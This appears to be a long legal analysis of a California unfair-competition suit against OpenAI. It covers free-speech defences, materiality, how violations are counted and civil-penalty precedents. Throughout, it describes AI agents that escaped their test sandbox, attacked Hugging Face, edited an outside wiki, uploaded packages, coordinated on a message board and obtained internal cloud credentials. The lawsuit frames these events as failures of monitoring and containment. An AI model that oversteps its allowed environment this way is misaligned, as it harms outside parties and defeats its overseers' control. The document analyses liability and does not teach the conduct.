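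"Robust monitoring", the phrase Bonta attributes to OpenAI, is more useful to him. "Robust" may be puffery, but "monitoring" is a factual claim, since a monitor either runs on a test or does not. Similarly, a judge might find "secure" too vague to be false when it describes a sandbox, but a statement that agents had no internet access would be specific enough. In the 23andMe case, Bonta is challenging claims that the company's security met the highest industry standards, which a court can check against those standards. Few accepted standards exist for containing AI agents, so a similar claim from OpenAI would be harder to disprove.

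### The free-speech defence

AI safety is a matter of public debate, and OpenAI is likely to argue that the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects its contributions to that debate. The leading California decision on this defence is *Kasky v. Nike*.

In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of tolerating abusive conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. It claimed, among other things, that factory workers were paid in line with local wage laws and received free meals and health care. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued under the UCL and the False Advertising Law, alleging that these claims were false. Nike argued that it had been defending itself in a political controversy, and two lower courts agreed.

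The California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky in 2002 by four votes to three. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and the UCL does not apply to noncommercial speech, so the court had to decide whether Nike's statements were commercial. It considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content together. Speech is generally commercial if a business makes factual claims about its own products or operations to customers or people likely to influence them, such as reporters, in order to promote sales.

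Nike's statements met this test. University athletic departments buy large quantities of sports shoes, and Nike had urged shoppers, in one letter to a newspaper, to remember its leadership on factory conditions. The majority added that Nike could easily check the facts about its own factories before making claims about them. Nike remained free to argue about policy, including how much responsibility companies should bear for conditions abroad.

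The court decided only that the suit could proceed, not whether Nike had lied. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2003 without ruling on the free-speech question, and the parties then settled. *Kasky* therefore binds the San Francisco court, but OpenAI could ask the US Supreme Court to take up the question again. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented from the dismissal, thought Nike would probably have won. One of his main concerns was that California let people who had suffered no harm take a political argument to court. Proposition 64 has since ended that practice, and the concern also has less force when an elected attorney general brings the suit.

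OpenAI's statements about how it develops and tests its models closely resemble Nike's statements about how it had its shoes made. Both companies were answering public worries about conduct that customers could not see. OpenAI Group PBC clearly satisfies the speaker element of the test. The OpenAI Foundation could argue that a nonprofit is not engaged in commerce, though the Florida Attorney General alleges that the Foundation sets the organisation's safety mission and oversees the businesses that sell ChatGPT.

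A free-speech defence of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.6 would almost certainly fail, because the company is addressing potential users of a product it sells and highlighting the model's results in coding, biology and cybersecurity. But the state would find little on the page to challenge, since the claim that Sol is OpenAI's "strongest model yet" implies nothing about how the company contains it.

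A judge would probably treat OpenAI's factual claims about its own safeguards in a system card as commercial speech. On the launch page, OpenAI sends prospective users to the card for further safety results, which makes the card look like part of the sales material, though OpenAI could describe its cards as technical reports for researchers and regulators. Forecasts in the same document about the future of AI, or arguments about how governments should regulate it, would have stronger free-speech protection. A company cannot protect a false factual claim about its business by surrounding it with political comment.

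OpenAI's research blog post on how it monitors coding agents is the hardest of these statements to classify. As in *Kasky*, the facts concern the company's own operations, and it could easily verify them. But a researcher may publish such work to help other laboratories or invite criticism, without trying to sell anything. The state's best reply is that the claims reached likely buyers through the press. IT Brief UK repeated them, and it describes itself as a source of technology news for chief information officers and IT decision-makers, who choose software for companies. The California Supreme Court expressly included reporters who are likely to pass a message on to buyers in the audience for commercial speech. OpenAI would answer that any newsworthy research eventually reaches some buyers, so a broad reading would treat all corporate science as advertising.

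Much of the evidence in this case comes from OpenAI's own publications, and a judge may hesitate to penalise the company for an incomplete description in a research post if developers would likely publish less as a result. That risk is smaller if the state challenges only plain factual claims that OpenAI could have checked with its own engineers, and greater if it challenges scientific judgements about how well monitoring works.

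### Would a ChatGPT customer care?

A false statement about something trivial is not deceptive in the legal sense. The usual test is whether a reasonable person would consider the information important in deciding what to do. For OpenAI's commercial statements, that decision is mainly whether to use its products.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument that its internal tests do not meet this standard. People who pay for ChatGPT want useful answers and want their data to stay private, and the July incident affected neither. Most of the agents ran on a model that customers could not buy. The public version of GPT-5.6 has protections that OpenAI left out of the tests, and the company's own measurements suggest that they make a large difference. In the 23andMe case, by contrast, customers had handed over genetic data, so a claim about security described part of what they were paying for. Before July,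 few ChatGPT subscribers would have known whether OpenAI ran hacking tests.

The state can reply that people often care how a company makes a product, even when the product itself is no different. Nike evidently thought its customers wanted to know about its factories, though working conditions there don't change how a shoe fits. California courts have accepted similar reasoning about goods falsely labelled as made in the United States. OpenAI also seems to believe that safety attracts customers. Florida alleges that OpenAI aims safety messages specifically at families, and companies seldom advertise qualities they expect buyers to ignore. The Stack quotes a speaker named Bhardwaj, whose talk on agent sandboxes became public days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, saying that a company can "lose trust once and it's very hard to regain".

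The argument is strongest for businesses that use OpenAI's agents. They may give an agent access to their code, accounts and customer records, so it matters to them whether OpenAI can keep its agents within limits. Even if no customer data was involved, a careful corporate buyer would want to know, before signing a contract, that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack and that agents obtained credentials for parts of OpenAI's own cloud systems. The 100-fold reduction offers some reassurance, but it comes from a test that OpenAI created after the breach.

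The people harmed by the testing were not the same people who heard the assurances. Hugging Face and the operators of the other systems that agents entered were not deciding whether to subscribe to ChatGPT, and it is hard to say what they would have done differently if OpenAI had been more candid. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled "the public" as well as its customers, and the fraudulent prong does refer to members of the public. But *Kasky* ties the state's power over OpenAI's speech to the speech's commercial purpose, so the deception claim is stronger if it centres on buyers. The harm to outsiders fits better under the unfair prong.

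The state could therefore find OpenAI's corporate sales records more useful than anything on the company's website. Large companies commonly send suppliers detailed security questionnaires before buying software. If any of them asked OpenAI how it isolates and monitors models during testing, the question would be evidence that the subject mattered to a buyer, and OpenAI's answer might contain the specific factual claim that its public statements lack.

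## How courts count violations and set penalties

If the People prove their UCL claim under any of the three prongs, the judge must impose a civil penalty for every violation. The total depends on how many violations the judge counts and how much OpenAI must pay for each. In past cases, the average penalty per violation has ranged from less than 20 cents to the $2,500 maximum.

### What section 17206 requires

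Section 17206 of the Business and Professions Code makes anyone who engages in unfair competition liable for a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 17206*, also covers anyone who "has engaged" in unfair competition, so OpenAI could not avoid a penalty by fixing its sandbox after the breach.

The People are asking for $2,500 per violation, which is the most a judge can award under section 17206. The section sets no minimum. By contrast, California's law against submitting false claims for payment to the state carries a penalty of $5,500 to $11,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, according to the California Attorney General.

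When setting the penalty, the judge must consider at least one relevant circumstance that the parties raise. Section 17206 lists the nature and seriousness of the misconduct, the number of violations, the misconduct's persistence, duration and wilfulness, and the defendant's assets, liabilities and net worth. The judge may also consider circumstances not on the list, and no factor has a fixed weight. Two judges could therefore set quite different amounts for the same conduct, and an appeal court might well uphold both.

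A judge who finds a violation must impose some penalty, though one who sympathised with OpenAI could choose a token sum. In 1984 an appeal court reversed a trial judge for imposing no penalty in a case against the National Association of Realtors, as the Court of Appeal noted in *P. v. Beaumont Investment* (2003).

### What counts as one violation

The UCL does not define what counts as a single violation, so courts decide case by case. The Beaumont court, repeating a formula from 1972, said the answer depends on the type of violation, the number of victims and how often the defendant repeated the conduct.

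The California Supreme Court addressed how to count violations in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973). Door-to-door encyclopedia sellers had made at least 25 separate misrepresentations to each potential customer, and the attorney general argued that every misrepresentation was a violation. The court instead counted one violation for each potential customer who heard them, regardless of the number of misrepresentations.

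That rule stops prosecutors from multiplying a penalty by splitting a single sales pitch into several violations. It works well when each victim deals with the seller once, but badly when a company wrongs the same person repeatedly, because the wrongs after the first would add nothing to the penalty.

Newspaper advertising raised a different problem because a single statement can reach a huge number of people. *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (McConnell, 2022), an appeal court decision about the marketing of surgical mesh, reviewed the main cases. In *Olson* (1979), a real estate agent had placed a misleading advertisement in Southern California newspapers eight times. The prosecutors wanted to count violations by circulation. For the *Los Angeles Times* alone, that could have led to a penalty of more than $2.5 billion under each of two statutes, which the appeal court said would violate due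 process. The trial judge had allowed only one violation for each day the advertisement appeared in a single edition of a newspaper.

The appeal court rejected both methods. It held that each publication was at least one violation, and that the state could add one for every person who read the advertisement or responded by buying or inquiring. It said this count would be "reasonably related to the gain or the opportunity for gain" from the deception. The principle is sensible, but proving how many people read a newspaper advertisement is very hard.

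Later courts made it easier to prove the number of violations. In *Morse* (1993), a lawyer mailed misleading offers to help homeowners record homestead declarations, which protect some of a home's value from creditors. The appeal court accepted one violation for each letter he sent, whether or not the recipient responded, because he had aimed the letters at homeowners and designed them to be noticed and read. In *JTH Tax* (2013), a tax preparation company advertised on television and in newspapers. The trial judge based the number of violations on a percentage of the total audience, using Nielsen ratings for the television advertisements. The appeal court agreed that the state did not have to show how many people had seen the advertisements.

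Counting each letter as a violation is easy to defend because each one is a separate attempt to persuade a particular person. The audience estimate in *JTH Tax* is more debatable because it is close to the circulation count that *Olson* rejected. The main differences are that the judge in *JTH Tax* applied a discount and the company considered its advertisements an effective way to reach its target customers.

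*Beaumont* shows how courts count violations that arise from a company's conduct rather than its statements. The defendants ran mobile home parks where they forced tenants to accept long leases that violated a local rent ordinance, then collected too much rent every month. The trial judge counted 154 leases and 6,985 rent collections as UCL violations. The defendants argued that only about 80 spaces were affected and that *Jayhill* required a count by victim. The appeal court disagreed, holding that *Jayhill* was not a test for every case and that each rent collection was a separate act that enriched the defendants at a tenant's expense.

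The landlord case is probably the most useful older precedent for the state, because it allows violations to be counted by act. But the landlords chose to collect the rent each month, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose each of its agents' actions. OpenAI can argue that the court should count only the company's own decisions, such as starting a test or leaving a channel open, because the agents' actions resulted from them. The state can answer that a company that sets thousands of automated actions in motion should not pay less than one that performs them by hand. OpenAI's way of counting fits better if the claim is about careless management, and the state's fits better if it is about harm to outsiders.

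The nursing home case *Casa Blanca* (1984) may be the closest to a dispute about unsafe operations. The court found it reasonable to combine several kinds of breach into one violation while penalizing some especially serious acts or conditions separately. The defendant paid $167,500 for 67 violations, the maximum of $2,500 each, and the appeal court called the sum "more than fair and reasonable". Under this approach, a judge who finds a few grave failures could impose the maximum penalty for each without counting every action by every agent.

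A court could also count violations by the day. *Olson* rejected a daily count only as a fixed rule for newspaper advertisements, so a judge could still use one where it made sense. A continuing failure, such as running a test without proper monitoring, involves no letters or payments to count, and its start and end dates may be the easiest things to prove. The weakness of a daily count is that it treats a day when one agent looked at a forbidden web page the same as a day when hundreds attacked a company.

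Most of these precedents involve businesses that profited, or hoped to profit, from each violation. OpenAI earned nothing when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it can argue that counting their actions would not reflect any gain. The state could reply that OpenAI gained by saving time and money on precautions, but it saved them only once per test, no matter how many actions the agents took. The state could make a better argument from *Beaumont*, where the court gave the nature and extent of the public injury as a further reason to accept the trial judge's count.

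### The count in Johnson & Johnson

The most detailed modern example is the case against Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon, which made mesh implants to treat incontinence and prolapse in women. The attorney general sued in 2016, alleging that the companies hid serious risks, including chronic pain, from doctors and patients. After a nine-week trial without a jury, Judge Eddie Sturgeon found that they violated the UCL and the False Advertising Law.

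Sturgeon counted every time the companies had circulated a deceptive message that could be quantified. Each set of instructions packed with a device counted as a violation, as did each brochure, lecture or visit to the product website. A forensic accountant hired by the state supplied the calculation methods.

| Communication | UCL violations | False Advertising Law violations | Result on appeal |
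|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions packed with devices | 35,343 | 31,000 | Upheld |
| Printed material that sales staff ordered for doctors | 41,277 | 27,115 | Upheld |
| Printed material requested through a telephone hotline | 4,792 | 3,513 | Upheld |
| Visits to the product website | 29,011 | 21,839 | Upheld |
| Lectures and training for doctors | 61 | 50 | Upheld |
| Sales visits to doctors | 8,191 | 6,066 | Struck out |
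| Meals with doctors | 8,199 | 6,029 | Struck out |
| Health fairs | 2,575 | 2,505 | Struck out |
| Other events and outreach | 23,902 | 23,727 | Upheld |
| Total at trial | 153,351 | 121,844 | 241,630 of 275,195 upheld |

The UCL figures are higher partly because that law has a four-year time limit, compared with three years for the False Advertising Law. Sturgeon set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half of what the attorney general had requested. The total for 275,195 violations was $343,993,750.

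On appeal, the companies proposed two ways of counting that would have produced fewer violations. One was to count the days on which they had made deceptive statements. The other was to base the count on the rate at which women with implants needed further surgery, which would have tied it to physical harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in a brief filed during the appeal, argued for counting the consumers to whom a company advertised, at least where the advertising was a process involving many communications.

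*Jayhill* partly supports the Chamber's argument. A doctor who received ten brochures about the same implant was one potential victim, much like a customer who heard 25 falsehoods about an encyclopedia. But the encyclopedia sellers could have told all their falsehoods in a single conversation, while Ethicon produced and sent each brochure separately, with a new chance of making a sale each time.

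McConnell upheld counting each communication as a violation. She relied on *Morse* and *JTH Tax*, reasoning that Ethicon had aimed its material at small, well-defined groups (doctors who might implant the mesh and patients who might need it), unlike the mass audience in *Olson*. Her reasoning would support counting the security documents that OpenAI sends to particular corporate buyers. It would give less support for counting a general safety statement that anyone could read online, although the judge in the Johnson & Johnson case did count visits to a website.

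The companies also complained that the accountant had inflated the number of brochures by projecting one salesperson's orders onto the whole sales force and ignoring copies that nobody handed out. McConnell agreed that the accountant should have tried to correct for undistributed copies. But the companies had admitted that they could not tell how many they had distributed, and they never suggested a better method. The count probably left out many violations, because it excluded periods for which the companies lacked data. A defendant with poor records therefore takes a risk by attacking the state's estimate, especially if it offers none of its own.

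### Why the appeal court cut the total

The state did worse with spoken statements because it had counted sales visits, meals and health fairs without evidence of what anyone said at them. Its accountant conceded that he did not know whether a given visit or meal involved any discussion of mesh. Sturgeon inferred that the conversations were deceptive because Ethicon had trained its sales staff to deliver the same messages as its printed material.

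McConnell rejected that inference. Training may show what a company wants its employees to say, but it is weak evidence of what they said in a particular conversation months or years later, and nobody suggested that the staff had read from a script. She removed penalties of $17,821,250 for sales visits, $17,785,000 for meals and $6,350,000 for health fairs, which reduced the total to $302,037,500. She upheld the penalties for written material because Sturgeon had prepared a 23-page appendix explaining why each item was deceptive.

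Bonta's count of loss-of-control incidents would have the same weakness as a count of sales visits if the state cannot show what happened in each incident. The state would need logs, or at least a reliable description, of each incident before seeking a penalty for it. OpenAI's alleged refusal to provide details therefore matters to the size of any penalty as well as to liability.

### Sampling in Ashford University

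The state does not always have to prove each violation individually. In *People v. Ashford University* (2024), a trial judge found that an online university and its former parent company, Zovio, had misled prospective students for more than a decade. The judge counted 1,243,099 violations of the UCL and the False Advertising Law. According to *Cal. appeals court affirms use of statistical sampling* (2024), the appeal court approved the general approach to the calculation, including the use of sampling, in which experts examine a selection of the evidence and project the results onto the rest.

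The same division of the Court of Appeal decided both this case and Johnson & Johnson, and the two rulings are consistent. The state lost on Ethicon's sales visits because it had no evidence of what anyone said, and so no basis for extrapolating. A representative sample supplies such evidence, though the parties can still dispute how the experts chose it and how large their margin of error was.

Sampling could suit the case against OpenAI, because software agents leave far more complete records than salespeople do. An expert could classify a random sample of the agents' actions as harmless, unauthorised or destructive, then estimate the total number of each kind. But a sample taken only from the attack on Hugging Face would be weak evidence of what agents did in the other incidents.

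The university's penalty was $22,375,782, or $18 per violation. According to Justia's *People v. Ashford University, LLC*, the appeals court cut it by $933,453 because the trial judge had inadvertently included violations outside the False Advertising Law's time limit. The judge had counted about four and a half times as many violations as Sturgeon did in the mesh case, but the original penalty was only about one-fifteenth as large because the amount per violation was much lower.

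### How judges choose the amount

Sturgeon's reasons for choosing $1,250 closely follow the list in section 17206. He called the misconduct "grave" because surgeons had permanently implanted the devices and some patients suffered debilitating pain. There were hundreds of thousands of violations over 17 years, and the companies had knowingly concealed the risks. The total penalty was also less than 1% of Johnson & Johnson's net worth of $70.4 billion.

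The companies objected that the communications were all different and could not deserve the same penalty. McConnell replied that all the communications had concealed serious risks of the same products. That reasoning would be harder to apply to OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents, which apparently range from trivial to severe. A judge would have good reason to group the incidents and set a different penalty for each group.

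The companies also argued that the mesh, not their statements, had caused any injuries. McConnell rejected this argument because the statements were about the mesh's safety. Bonta could apply similar reasoning to OpenAI's assurances, but the link between the statements and the harm is weaker because believing the assurances did not expose Hugging Face to the attack.

The Johnson & Johnson companies said they had vetted their warnings carefully, and McConnell took this as support for the finding that the deception was deliberate. OpenAI faces a similar problem if it describes its safety reviews in detail, because a careful review suggests good faith but may also prove that staff knew about a danger before the company went ahead.

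In *Beaumont*, the trial judge set a total penalty of $525,000, roughly the excess rent the landlords had collected, without assigning an amount to each violation. The average was about $37 per violation. The landlords had broken the ordinance for 13 years while collecting an estimated $75 million in rent, and their conduct had forced a substantial number of tenants from their homes. The judge nonetheless showed some leniency because the conduct was only unlawful, not unfair or fraudulent.

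The size of the penalty could therefore depend on which prongs Bonta proves. Proving deception as well as unsafe testing could justify a larger penalty. If he proved only that OpenAI had violated another law, under the unlawful prong, the company could cite *Beaumont* to argue for a low penalty.

Other cases mentioned in *Beaumont* show how widely amounts vary:

| Case | What the court counted | Average penalty |
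|---|---|---|
| *Dollar Rent-A-Car* (1989) | More than 500,000 misleading rental contracts, plus other conduct | Less than $0.20 |
| *Parkmerced* (1988) | 4,259 tenants charged illegal fees | $50 |
| *Cappuccio* (1988) | 592 violations involving underweight squid | $124.20 |
| *Bestline* (1976) | 3,000 misled prospective distributors | About $330 |
| *Casa Blanca* (1984) | 67 nursing home violations | $2,500 |

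In this group, the case with the fewest violations had the highest average penalty per violation, and the case with the most violations had the lowest. There are exceptions, most obviously Johnson & Johnson, but judges evidently consider the total penalty as well as the amount per violation, so a prosecutor who persuades a judge to count ten times as many violations should not expect ten times as much money.

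Either side would find it hard to overturn the trial judge's choice of penalty. Appeals courts review it only for abuse of discretion and do not reweigh the evidence. In 2003 the Beaumont court knew of only two reported decisions that had faulted a civil penalty, and in both the trial judge had been too lenient. The later reductions in the mesh and university cases corrected specific errors about evidence and time limits, but did not change the penalty for each remaining violation.

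### Two penalties for one act

A single act can lead to penalties under more than one statute. The False Advertising Law has the same $2,500 ceiling as the Unfair Competition Law and the same list of circumstances for courts to consider (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 17536*). Both laws make their penalties cumulative unless a statute provides otherwise, and in *Toomey* (1984) an appeal court read this as allowing "double fines". One deceptive brochure can therefore cost a company up to $5,000. In *Beaumont*, the trial judge counted each rent collection under both laws, which raised the total from 7,139 to 14,124 violations.

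Bonta would need a separate claim under the False Advertising Law to collect the second penalty from OpenAI, and the complaint's caption does not cite that law. The same principle allows a UCL penalty in addition to a penalty under another law, and Bonta seeks both in the Gatalog case.

Proving that the same conduct violates several prongs of the UCL does not obviously add a second penalty. McConnell wrote that Ethicon had violated the UCL in at least two ways, by acting fraudulently and by breaking the False Advertising Law, yet each communication counted only once under the UCL. The additional ground helped justify the amount of the penalty. If OpenAI's testing was both unfair and unlawful, the natural reading of these cases is that each violation still carries one UCL penalty.

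Under *Business and Professions Code section 17206.2* (Public.Law), a court may add a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation if the unfair competition targeted service members or veterans. This provision would be hard to apply to agents that attacked computers regardless of who used them.

Bonta wants penalties against each defendant, which could in theory double the amount if both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC were liable. The judges in the two leading cases did not multiply penalties by the number of defendants. Sturgeon made one award against Johnson & Johnson and two subsidiaries, after the parties had agreed that any judgment would apply equally to all three. In *Beaumont*, the judge divided a single sum between the two defendants according to the number of affected tenants in each park. To collect twice for the same test, the state would probably have to prove that each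 organisation committed its own violation.

### Excessive fines

The US and California constitutions both prohibit excessive fines. California courts decide whether a penalty is excessive by considering how culpable the defendant was, how the penalty compares with the harm, what similar statutes provide, and whether the defendant can pay. An appeal court accepts the trial judge's factual findings unless they are clearly wrong, but decides for itself whether the penalty is excessive. OpenAI would therefore have a better chance of getting a fresh review of a large total by arguing that it is excessive than by challenging how the violations were counted.

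McConnell applied this test to the reduced penalty of $302 million. The companies were highly culpable because they had concealed the risks for almost 20 years, and some of the patients' injuries were irreversible. Johnson & Johnson could easily afford the sum, which was less than 0.5% of its net worth. The only similar statute the parties cited weighed against the penalty, because it capped certain federal penalties for medical devices at $1 million. McConnell gave this little weight, noting that Sturgeon could have imposed a penalty twice as large under California law.

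The companies also argued that they had no fair warning of such a large penalty, apparently the largest to survive an appeal under these laws. McConnell said the penalty's size alone did not make it unfair. The maximum for each violation had been law for decades, and an agreement the companies signed with the attorney general in October 2012 put them on direct notice that they could be liable. They could have changed their marketing then but did not.

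OpenAI had no comparable notice from California before July, because Bonta announced his investigation only in September. OpenAI could also argue that no earlier case had established how a court would count the actions of an AI agent. The published maximum penalty would probably defeat a claim that OpenAI could not have expected a large one. The lack of notice is a stronger argument against an unusual method of counting, particularly one that treated every automated command as a separate violation.

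*Beaumont* helps OpenAI more on proportionality. The maximum penalty for the 14,124 violations would have exceeded $35 million, which the trial judge recognised as an excessive fine because it was so far out of proportion to the landlords' illicit gains. OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face brought it no gain and did limited damage. The state would point to OpenAI's resources and the warning signs staff saw before the attack. But a company's wealth shows only that it can pay a large penalty, so the state would still have to justify the amount by OpenAI's conduct and the resulting harm.

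## Possible violation counts and totals for OpenAI

The People want $2,500 for every UCL violation they prove at trial. EconoTimes reports that rate but gives no number of violations or total. Bonta says the full extent of the violations is still unknown. He can leave the count to an expert witness, as the state did against Johnson & Johnson.

The state wants that rate applied to each defendant, but the complaint refers to both organisations as "OpenAI" and does not separate their conduct (Rijo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). The state's best basis for a second penalty is the allegation that the OpenAI Foundation appoints the for-profit company's board and is responsible for reviewing its safety practices.

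### Maximum penalties for the testing

Multiplying $2,500 by different numbers known from the case gives very different maximum penalties for a single defendant. These totals are illustrations, and the state has not requested them.

| Unit | Number | Maximum penalty | Would a court accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to run the July test | 1 | $2,500 | Possibly, but it ignores the other failures |
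| Days covered by Hugging Face's log | 5 | $12,500 | Probably, for a continuing failure |
| Loss-of-control incidents | 80 | $200,000 | Probably, if the state can document them |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million | Possibly |
| Agents that used the message board | 1,200 | $3 million | Probably not |
| Edits to DseWiki | 17,000 | $42.5 million | Possibly, at a low rate |
| Logged actions in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $44 million | Probably not at the full rate |

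The state could not add up all the rows, because several describe the same events. For example, the 700 attacking agents are among the 1,200 and carried out the 17,600 actions. The wiki edits were separate, so the state could combine the two largest counts, for a maximum of $86.5 million.

### Are the agents' actions OpenAI's acts?

The largest totals depend on counting each action an agent took as a separate business act by OpenAI. The complaint contains support for and against counting this way. The California Attorney General's Office refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as if the company had carried it out, but two paragraphs later calls the attack "the predictable result" of OpenAI's internal culture. If the attack was a result of that culture, the acts to count are the decisions that led to it.

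Bonta's remarks at the press conference raise the same difficulty. The failures he listed, as Wells quotes him, were all in how people at OpenAI built, tested and contained the models. A judge who counted violations by those failures would find only a few per test, so the strongest argument for OpenAI's liability also leads to a low penalty.

Automated acts can still count as separate violations. A company that programs a machine to send 10,000 misleading letters can expect a court to count 10,000 violations, even though no employee sent them by hand. But that machine does exactly what the company wants, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to solve hacking tasks inside a sandbox, not on Hugging Face's servers.

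The state can reply that it does not have to prove intent, and that OpenAI chose to let its agents decide how to pursue their goals. This is a good argument for holding the company liable but a weaker one for counting every step as a violation, because many of the logged actions would have harmed nobody on their own.

A log entry is also an unreliable unit, since the number of entries depends partly on what the victim's software records. Another company might have logged the same attack as 5,000 actions or 50,000. OpenAI could cite *Jayhill*, the encyclopedia case, in which the California Supreme Court refused to count separately the at least 25 falsehoods told to each customer. A judge who reasoned the same way would count at most one violation for each of the 700 agents, which took an average of about 25 actions each.

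One argument for counting each agent as a violation is that OpenAI started every one of them. But the number of agents partly reflects how the company divided the work, and one agent running for ten hours could do as much damage as ten agents running for one hour each. The state would have particular trouble counting the roughly 500 agents that used the message board without joining the attack. If using the board were enough for a violation, the state could also try to count the 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, for a maximum penalty of $175 million. Most of that traffic passed through OpenAI's own systems, so it would be a strange basis for a penalty meant to protect the public.

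The wiki edits are a better unit for counting violations because each one changed someone else's website. But many wikis invite anyone to edit, so the state would need to show that the agents broke DseWiki's rules or damaged its pages. The uploads to RubyGems raise a similar question. The complaint alleges "thousands" of them, and every thousand would add up to $2.5 million in penalties.

### Incidents and days

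Loss-of-control incidents are probably the most defensible unit for counting violations under the testing claim. Each incident is a separate failure by OpenAI, however many commands its agents ran. Counting incidents would resemble the approach in *Casa Blanca*, the nursing home case.

The count of more than 80 would probably fall at trial. Rijo notes that the state's press release calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", while the complaint describes only some of its 80 loss-of-control events as attacks on outsiders. If the state could prove only the 27 incidents OpenAI had publicly disclosed, the maximum penalty would be $67,500. The complaint says the known attacks may be "the tip of the iceberg", but even for 800 incidents the maximum would be $2 million.

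A daily count gives a similar result. If a judge found that OpenAI had tested without adequate monitoring every day from 1 May to 13 July, the maximum for those 74 days would be $185,000. The state would have to prove that unsafe tests were running on each day it counted.

Both units also reduce the problem of victims outside California, because they count decisions that OpenAI probably made in San Francisco. OpenAI has a stronger territorial objection to counting wiki edits or commands on other companies' servers, and those counts would also lead to the largest penalties.

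### Counting misleading statements

For the deception claim, the state could count statements, the time they stayed online or the people they reached. The audience figures in the table are assumptions.

| Unit | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety statements | 4 | $10,000 |
| Days one statement stayed online, for one year | 365 | $912,500 |
| Days one statement stayed online, for the full four-year limit | 1,461 | About $3.65 million |
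| Californian visitors to a page with a misleading claim | 100,000 | $250 million |
| Californian users or subscribers who saw a misleading claim | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

Counting one violation per statement would be easy to prove, but it would treat a page nobody visited the same as an advertisement seen across the state. A daily count is more realistic for a website, because OpenAI could have corrected or removed the page on any day. The state would still have to show when the statement became misleading. If an assurance of secure testing became misleading when agents took over the package service on 26 June, the count through 13 July would be 18 days, or $45,000.

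Counting violations by person gives much larger totals. According to Rijo, the complaint cites a worldwide figure of more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If Californians used ChatGPT at the world's average rate, about 4 million of the state's roughly 39 million residents would be weekly users, for a maximum of around $10 billion. This rough estimate may be low, because the Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT has "millions" of users in Florida, which has a much smaller population.

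The state would be wise to count only Californians. Applying the maximum of $2,500 per person to all 900 million users would give $2.25 trillion, which a court would almost certainly refuse to award. In Bonta's case against 23andMe, the same calculation would give about $17.5 billion for everyone affected, but about $2.1 billion for Californians alone, based on figures in the Miami Herald's *California attorney general sues 23andMe for data breach*.

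### People who never read the statement

A penalty for every Californian subscriber would be very hard to defend if a claim about sandboxes or monitoring appeared only on a research page. Using ChatGPT does not show that someone saw the claim, and most users have probably never opened a system card. *Olson*, the newspaper advertising case, points towards counting people who read or responded to a statement.

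*Morse*, the case about letters to homeowners, would help the state if OpenAI had emailed the claim to subscribers or displayed it when they signed up. The state might then not need to prove that each subscriber opened the message. *JTH Tax*, which allowed an estimate based on a reduced audience figure, might also help if OpenAI had used the claim in mass advertising.

For an ordinary web page, visitor records are probably the best evidence. OpenAI should be able to estimate how many people in California opened a page, and the appeal court in the Johnson & Johnson case upheld a count of website visits. OpenAI could ask the judge to count visitors rather than visits, so that ten visits by one customer to the same page would not count as ten violations. People who read about the claim in the press would be harder to include, since OpenAI did not publish the articles and may not know who read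 them.

### Why the deception claim could cost more

A page that misled 17,600 Californians would carry the same maximum penalty as all the logged actions in the Hugging Face attack combined. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so a statement could have millions of readers. The number of agent actions is limited, and it is doubtful that many of them would count as separate violations.

The deception claim also avoids the problem of acts that nobody chose, because someone at OpenAI decided to publish each statement. Courts have decades of experience counting advertisements, letters and brochures, but none counting the commands of an escaped AI agent.

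The statements with the largest audiences may be the hardest to penalise. Millions of people may have seen OpenAI describe safety as important, but a court could easily dismiss that as puffery. A specific false answer in a corporate security questionnaire would make a stronger case, though the maximum penalty would be only $2.5 million if 1,000 Californian companies received it. For a multibillion-dollar penalty to be plausible, the state would need a statement that was both specific and widely read, and OpenAI is not known to have made one about its internal tests.

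### Applying the penalty factors

The judge also has to decide how much of the $2,500 to impose, and the factors in section 17206 do not all favour the state.

OpenAI compares well on seriousness with Johnson & Johnson, whose mesh implants left some patients with irreversible injuries. The known loss of customer data at Hugging Face was limited. The state can respond that its complaint also covers foreign health databases and the takeover of critical systems at OpenAI, and that the attack could have been much worse. A judge could consider that danger, but would have less reason to impose the maximum penalty for harm that did not happen.

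The misconduct was persistent but lasted a fairly short time. More than 80 incidents suggest a recurring failure, and agents were back on the internet within days of the package service's collapse in July. But the main events took place over about three months, while Johnson & Johnson's deception lasted 17 years. Proof that OpenAI kept testing unsafely after the breach would make the violations look worse, because by then it could not claim to be surprised.

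Wilfulness will probably be the main dispute. The state alleges that OpenAI "consistently and aggressively moved forward" despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. In June, the on-call team advised that the test need not stop, but this supports the allegation only if the team's members understood how far the agents had gone. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to remove the models' refusals, so their deliberate removal is weaker evidence of wilful misconduct than ignoring a security alert.

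According to Rijo, the complaint presents OpenAI's commercial growth as a motive. It recounts how the company moved from a nonprofit to a capped-profit structure and then lifted the cap, and it quotes a 2017 message that "making the money for us sounds great and all". Florida's complaint includes the same remark and cites a news story about the diary of OpenAI's president as its source. A private thought from 2017 is poor evidence of why engineers did not monitor a test nine years later. Emails showing that managers refused to pay for isolation or rushed the test to meet a launch date would be much better evidence.

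The statute does not list cooperation as a factor, but the judge may consider it as another relevant circumstance. The complaint accuses OpenAI of continuing to "stonewall" the attorney general's office, while Boone reports that the company says it has engaged constructively. A judge might give OpenAI credit for strengthening its safeguards but hold missing information against it. Raising a reasonable legal objection to part of a subpoena should not increase the penalty, but withholding records without a legal right to do so would be much more damaging.

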